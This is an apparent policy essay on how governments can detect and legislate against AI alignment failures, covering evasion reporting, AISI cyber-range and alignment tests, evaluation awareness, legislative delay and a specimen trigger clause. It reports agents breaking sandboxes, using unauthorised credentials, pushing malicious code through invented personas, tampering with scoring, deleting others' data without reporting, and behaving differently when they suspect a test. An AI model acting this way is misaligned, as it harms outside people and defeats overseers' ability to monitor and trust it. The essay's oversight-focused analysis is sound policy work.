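The main objection to requiring developers to report evasion is the number of reports it could produce. Agents run into blocked commands all the time, and many try another route, so a loose definition of evasion could lead to thousands of trivial reports. A law could limit the duty to cases where a model gets past a control that its developer or user had deliberately set, and let developers report repeated minor cases together. Developers would still file some trivial reports, but missing the next escape would be worse.

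The Commerce Department would not have to tell Australia or Brazil what it received. A middle power could ask the United States for access, or require the same reports from any developer that sells AI in its market. Its government would need staff to read them, but the cost need not be prohibitive. Croxton and colleagues estimated that a voluntary reporting hub for the whole United States would cost US$10 million to US$25 million a year.

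## What governments learn from tests of AI models

A government that expects few useful incident reports can turn to tests instead. In 2024 British ministers described AISI's tests as an early warning system, and India's committee allowed for new laws if AI developed worrying capabilities. Relying on tests makes sense for hacking or weapons, where testers know what to look for. But most of these tests measure what a model can do when asked, so they may not detect alignment failures, in which a model does something nobody asked for.

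### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In a capability test, testers give the model a dangerous goal, such as breaking into a network, and count how often it succeeds. They usually first switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

In an alignment test, testers give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password it has no permission to use, and count how often it misbehaves. AISI (2026) treats "respecting the limits it has been given" as part of a model's alignment.

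Tests of what a model can do and tests of what it tends to do can give opposite results. One agent might be able to take over a bank's network but never try unless a person told it to. A weaker agent might routinely use any password it finds but lack the skill to do much damage with the access. If a government plans to legislate once models reach a certain level of hacking ability, only the first agent will prompt a law. Yet the second agent has an alignment problem, which will matter more if a more capable successor has the same habit.

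Capability tests are useful for assessing the risk of misuse because a criminal already intends harm, so the open question is how much the model can help. They also give an upper limit on the damage an uncontrolled model could do, but they don't show how likely the model is to behave harmfully.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI's strongest recent evidence is about capability. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest "cyber range" so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers of this range, unlike those of an earlier one, did not plant a way in. Models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost.

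| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

These results don't show that the public version of either model could break into a real company. AISI had disabled the safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have done better with a larger budget or a skilled person steering them. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The response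 was again advice, much as it had been after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

A minister could reasonably use Zero Energy to argue for controls on who may use such models. The paper is much weaker evidence about alignment failure, because both models did what the testers told them to do.

Capability results also go out of date quickly. In its first published tests, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack simulation in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Anthropic had not released a new model between the tests, so a government that orders tests only when a new model launches could miss an improvement of this size.

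### How a capability test exposed an alignment failure

The AISI tests of July 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, were also capability tests. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, so the usual measure of success was whether they retrieved it.

AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

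On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Staff had not learned of the behaviour from the test scores, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Without that unusual traffic, the institute might have recorded 122 results and learned much later, or never, what some agents had done to get them.

The test's design partly explains the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the problem appear unsolvable unless the agent went outside the task, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

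Developers can miss such behaviour too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the other one, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered about seven months later while gathering transcripts requested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

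### Results from alignment tests

Anthropic has also tested for this kind of behaviour directly. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, as Help Net Security reported in "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026). Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

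Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws than its predecessors. Under a trigger based on hacking ability, it would therefore have counted as more dangerous than Mythos 5, although it went outside the sandbox over 90% less often. Both measures could be right, because a more capable model can break limits less often but do more damage when it does.

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers, as InternetUA notes in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors", 2026). Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker on 1 December to provide independent results.

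One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, including these:

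| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, also cheated least. A government would put it near the top of its list of dangers if it ranked models by capability, but at the bottom if it ranked them by cheating. The developer's name is also a poor guide, because Google makes both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

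A low rate of cheating can still produce many cases. If a company gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100,000 tasks and the rate held, the model would cheat on 800. The rate probably wouldn't hold exactly, since real work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The figures also don't show how serious each case was, and a minister would care much more about an agent that falsified a safety check than about one that took a harmless shortcut.

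AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports treating capability and conduct separately. In July, AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own hacking tests, and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI thinks is because training details matter as well as ability. The true rates may be higher, since the monitor could have missed some cases.

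Cheating also makes capability tests less reliable. If a model finds the answer online instead of breaking into the simulated system, testers may credit it with a skill it lacks. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results, which takes time. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### When a model suspects a test

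A model that recognises an alignment test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, so testers may learn little about its usual behaviour. Researchers call this recognition test awareness, or evaluation awareness. Capability tests mostly avoid this problem.

It is now very common for AI models to consider that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model could consider this and still behave as usual.

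Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act differently when they think they are being tested. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from its automated audits. According to Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

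A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it assumes that nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of AISI's July test. In it, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

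Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such reasoning could suggest that the July behaviour was an accident of testing and would not occur in real use. They reject this conclusion because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Their advice seems right, particularly since the people it targeted in July really existed.

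Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests but disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low but acknowledged that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

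An invented example shows how much this can weaken the evidence from a passed test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model habitually breaks the limits people set for it. The official also thinks a well-behaved model always passes the test.

- If a badly behaved model would pass only 10% of the time, a clean result reduces the official's estimate from 20% to about 2%.
- If a badly behaved model can recognise the test and would pass 80% of the time, a clean result reduces it only to about 17%.

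A failed test would be strong evidence against a model whether or not the model had detected that it was being tested. Test awareness therefore weakens passing results most, and those are the results a government would cite as a reason not to legislate.

Clean results still have some value because alignment tests can catch problems in recent models. In September, such tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers can also make scenarios more realistic, or look for the same behaviour in records of ordinary use. The second approach works only if testers can follow what agents do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

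For now, tests that find no problems are a fair argument against a ban or a licensing requirement. They are a poor reason to reject reporting duties, because reports would give governments evidence from outside the tests.

### Who sees the evidence, and when

Developers see test results first and in the most detail. In autumn 2026, two developers gave outsiders a closer view. Anthropic said in "An update on independent evaluators", published on 15 October, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

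OpenAI followed in mid-November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors may notice things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as how a company monitors the agents it uses internally. But the companies chose the assessors and set the terms, and the assessors cannot order changes. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a regulator that can fine the bank or close it.

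| Recipient | Basis for access | When evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI | Potentially while a model is in development |
| AISI | Voluntary access, with no legal right to it | Before and after release |
| Partner institutes abroad | Agreements and joint tests | When a partner shares its findings |
| Other governments | Published reports | After the tests, and often after release |

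AISI's position is good by the standards of middle powers, but it isn't secure. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests to improve their security and could not resume most of its testing until around the beginning of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with models before release. A shorter deadline would leave little time for slow work such as reading transcripts for signs of cheating.

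Governments without such access can still learn a good deal from what AISI publishes. AISI disclosed the July incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and published its analysis of why the model had behaved that way on 23 October. Anthropic's January case did not become public until September.

Agreements between institutes may give some countries more information. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and to work with it on good testing practice. It also works with the American government's testing centre, CAISI. In July the two published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of how well the Chinese model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Any government could read that assessment. But a partner that receives only the findings, without access to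 the model, can't check them or investigate questions the testers didn't think of.

### What other national institutes have tested

Singapore, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Australia belong to an international network of AI institutes that began work in November 2024. India was not among the founders.

The network's members have run tests together. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on hacking. Canada, South Korea and Japan also took part. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, including in different languages, and did not set out to judge whether particular models were safe. The exercise was useful preparation, especially for countries whose languages developers neglect, but it gives ministers little evidence for or against a law.

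The institutes' separate work is harder to compare.

- **Singapore** has put much of its effort into testing finished applications through its assurance sandbox.
- **Canada**'s institute reviewed OpenAI's safety protocols, but only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.
- **Japan**'s institute has published guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
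- **South Korea**'s institute has its part in the joint tests, and the AI Basic Act entitles the government to some developers' own safety results.
- **India**'s institute has no widely known test of a frontier model to its name.

None of the five appears to have published its own pre-release test of a leading American model, though they may have done confidential work. An institute with a small budget could reasonably leave such tests to AISI, but its government would then depend on Britain's access to the models, which the British government had to work to keep that autumn.

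### Would any test result lead to a law?

None of the eight governments appears to have said which test result would lead it to legislate. Britain's 2024 plan for capability thresholds and Kim Sung-won's bill in South Korea would help determine which developers or models a law covers, not whether to pass one. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, which leaves ministers to decide what to do with it.

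Governments have good reasons not to announce a pass mark. Developers might train their models to pass the test, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. A mark can also become outdated within months. If a government had promised in early 2026 to legislate once a model completed AISI's 32-step attack, it would have had to begin in April, and by December AISI had seen a model carry out a much harder one. The trigger would still have worked as intended, because it would have forced a decision eight months earlier.

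A promise about alignment tests would need more care. A government could commit to introducing a reporting duty within six months if, say, two leading developers' models deliberately got past a control in a test that AISI designed. The government should count only bad results and treat a clean one as inconclusive, because a model that recognised the test could behave well during it and so help to prevent the law.

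Testers make mistakes, as AISI did with its faulty prompts in July, so the government would want a second institute to repeat the test before acting. The institutes in Singapore and Japan could do this if developers gave them the same access they give AISI, but no law in either country requires that.

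## How long the step from evidence to law takes

Good evidence of an alignment failure binds nobody until a government has decided to act, passed a law and brought it into force. The whole delay, L, is the sum of five intervals:

> L = occurrence to detection + detection to report + report to decision + decision to enactment + enactment to force

### Where the time goes

The first two intervals can last days or most of a year. AISI noticed its agents' unsanctioned actions after three days and disclosed them a week later. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. OpenAI told the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months after banning it.

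Many laws also apply only once somebody misuses a system, so enforcement tends to come after harm. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

The table covers the other three intervals up to 5 December 2026. It dates each decision from the day a government announced or introduced a law.

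| Measure | Evidence to decision | Decision to enactment | Enactment to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: duties on frontier developers | About 5 months from the Medicare breach | No bill yet | – |
| Brazil: child-safety law | Bill came almost 3 years before the video | 42 days from video to signature | About 6 months |
| Britain: frontier AI law | Pledged by July 2024 | No bill after 28 months | – |
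| Britain: offence of creating intimate deepfakes | 12 days from the Grok surge | Already enacted in 2025 | 25 days after the decision |
| Canada: Bill C-34 | 106 days from the OpenAI meeting | In committee after 178 days | No date set |
| India: general AI law | 240 days from "no law" to talk of drafting | No bill yet | – |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | No single event | Passed May 2025 | About 3 months |
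| Singapore: ban on deepfakes of candidates | About 8 months from the fake Biden calls | 36 days | In place for the 2025 election |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | No single event | Roughly 3 years from the first bill | 392 days |

Governments moved fastest when they could use or amend an existing law, as Britain and Singapore did against deepfakes. India brought synthetic-media rules into force three and a half months after publishing guidelines that rejected a separate AI law.

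Some of the short intervals are misleading. Brazil's 42 days came at the end of a process that had begun 35 months earlier. South Korea's law took almost 13 months to come into force after the Assembly passed it, and companies can't be fined until more than two years after its passage.

Britain has in effect added another delay, because ministers want an international agreement before a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If they secure it only at the end of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, they will turn to a bill at least 41 months after Labour's pledge. Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and argue that countries can close gaps in their own law before then.

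A new statute could plausibly take two years in total. Australia took about five months to get from the breach to its announcement, which covers the first three intervals. Passing a bill might take another six months, though Canada's bill had gone almost that long without leaving committee. The law might then take 13 months to come into effect, as in South Korea. These add up to 24 months, or 31 if the original failure stayed hidden for seven months, as Anthropic's did.

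### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR publishes a widely used measure of the pace of AI progress. It measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

In METR's first data set, the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months and reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

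If the horizon doubles every T months and a law takes L months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the law applies. With a delay of 24 months and a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles six times, growing by a factor of 64. If a model could manage an eight-hour task when the evidence appeared, its successor would be able to manage a 512-hour task, or about 13 working weeks, by the time the law applied.

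| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months (Britain's deepfake offence) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3.5 months (India's synthetic-media rules) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 13 months (South Korea, enactment to force) | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months (the total above) | 64 times | 11 times |
| 28 months (Britain since the pledge) | 128 times | 16 times |

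The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. Even so, small changes in the doubling time compound. If it is within 10% of four months, horizons grow to between 44 and 102 times their starting length over two years.

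A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean a 64-fold increase in ability, let alone in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers a computer can check. Models do worse when the work is messier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on more open-ended work for the November update. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff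 judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

The gap may be larger inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal figure has grown more slowly than the trend predicts. If so, a factor of 64 is too high for real work.

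The horizon also doesn't measure whether a model respects limits, and an agent can open a forbidden file in seconds. The factor is better evidence that a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Rules that legislators write for agents that people supervise at the end of each day may end up applying to agents that work unattended for weeks.

### Powers passed in advance

Ministers can usually respond to new evidence much faster if Parliament has already given them the power to make regulations.

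Britain is trying this with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose own progress shows how slow the ordinary route can be. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). POST, Parliament's science and technology office, records that the bill was at report stage in the Commons the following May. It had not become law by early December 2026, almost 13 months after its introduction.

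Because the bill was still open to amendment, ministers could add to it fairly quickly. In August they proposed powers to ban risky technology suppliers from critical sectors. By early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson then conceded that existing rules might not always be enough.

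On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement to Parliament, ministers tabled a clause on AI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. The developer of a model used by an energy company could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

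If Smith is right, the clause covers developers as well as operators of essential services. It is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing before release. He voiced that opposition on 6 December, although Constantin reports that the head of MI6 had recently called for such testing to become normal. Ministers may want the power without intending to use it soon. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and a consultation with industry would have to follow, so even this route removes only part of the delay.

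The main objection to such powers is weak scrutiny. Smith points out that ministers tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. The August powers raise a similar worry. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that they adapt the rules Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks, but ministers would no longer have to name a banned supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said the powers would let the government act "before a threat materialises".

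Parliament can keep some control over urgent regulations without delaying them. British law has a procedure for regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a fixed period, often 28 or 40 days. MPs are under pressure to keep these regulations, however, because they are already in force when MPs debate them.

### Reporting first, with dates for review

Legislators can also pass reporting duties while they are still debating bans and licences. This shortens the time between detecting a problem and reporting it, and gives ministers better evidence for deciding on bans and licences later. California did this with SB 53.

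Starting early helps little if the definitions come late, as they have for the American law on reporting cyber incidents. A reporting threshold set too high can also miss related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act which found that neither law counts such incidents together. If the same agent opened one forbidden file at each of 30 companies, regulators might hear nothing. Counting these cases together would catch the pattern but also produce more false alarms.

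Review dates instead affect the time between report and decision. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. A law on AI could do the reverse and make ministers explain every six months why a voluntary code should not become binding. Ministers could still keep the code voluntary, but they would have to decide to do so.

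Fixed review dates don't suit a technology that changes this fast. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow almost threefold between six-monthly reviews and eightfold between annual ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) therefore proposes that test results, new uses or patterns of incidents should also be able to trigger an assessment.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles the response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and it is now central to AI companies' safety frameworks. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, its developer must strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. Most of these commitments are promises by companies,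 though, and companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves.

American unemployment law has a binding equivalent. Extra weeks of benefits start in a state, without a new law having to be passed mid-recession, when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. But after the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise, and Congress had to let states compare it with an earlier year. An AI trigger that responded only to a sudden increase in bad behaviour could fail in the same way, because a high but steady rate would never set it off.

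Companies can also game a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies into those above and those below it. A developer just above the threshold has an obvious reason to get below it. If the threshold counts training compute, the developer can get more of a model's ability from computing done while people use it, which existing compute thresholds ignore, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

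Legislators could instead define the threshold by what a model does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that such definitions focus on the right thing, but that regulators may have to rely on what companies tell them. An independent institute that can run its own tests reduces this problem if developers have to give it their models.

### A specimen trigger clause

The following clause combines these methods. It is written for a country whose AI institute has a legal right to test models. None of the eight institutes is known to have this right.

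> The institute must issue a certificate if it finds that, within 12 months, models from two or more developers have each bypassed, without any person's instruction, a control that their developer or user had set. The institute may rely on incident reports that it has verified, and on its own tests if a second institute has repeated them. It must decide within 60 days of receiving the evidence. Within 30 days of a certificate, the minister must either make regulations that require frontier developers to report such events within 72 hours or give parliament written reasons for refusing. The minister may not refuse solely because other tests found no problem. The regulations take effect at once and lapse after 40 days unless parliament approves them.

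If the institute finds, from tests and verified reports, that a model has got past a control, the minister must decide whether to make the rule. If the minister agrees, the rule takes effect within 90 days of the evidence arriving. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about two thirds in those 90 days, compared with a 64-fold increase over two years.

Suppose the first finding is a false alarm. A tester mistakenly leaves a line in a prompt that allows agents to use any password they find. Models from two developers use a password to leave the test network, and the institute concludes that they got past a control. A second institute writes its own prompt without that line, and the models stay inside the network. No certificate is issued, and the mistake has taken up a few weeks of work.

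If the second institute copied the faulty prompt, developers would have to comply with an unnecessary reporting duty for 40 days, or longer if parliament also missed the error. An error lasting that long is tolerable in a reporting rule but not in a ban on new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. A ban based on a faulty prompt would hold back more releases for no benefit.

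The clause would probably not have applied to the events of summer 2026. Models got past their safeguards before the Medicare breach in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July, but the clause requires two developers, and OpenAI had built the models in both cases. AISI's July test involved models from two developers, but AISI had given them internet access, so they had not got past a control to reach outsiders. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, but Anthropic could argue that a connection left open by mistake is not a control.

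Replacing "models from two or more developers" with "models on two or more occasions" would fix this miss. If the institute had received evidence of both OpenAI cases by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the second, the reporting duty could have been in force by 19 October, the day British ministers tabled their clause. However, the change would also mean that one careless developer could bring new duties on all its competitors.

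The indicator also misses developers that set no controls, because they have none to bypass. Parliament could list the controls that every developer must set, but that would be the kind of substantive rule the trigger was meant to postpone. If Parliament instead counted any unauthorised access, minor cases of agents taking shortcuts would set off the clause almost immediately.

No indicator helps with a failure that nobody notices, or with a model that detects a test and behaves well until it ends. A review date is a better safeguard in these cases because the minister would have to reconsider the question every six months, even if the institute had never issued a certificate.
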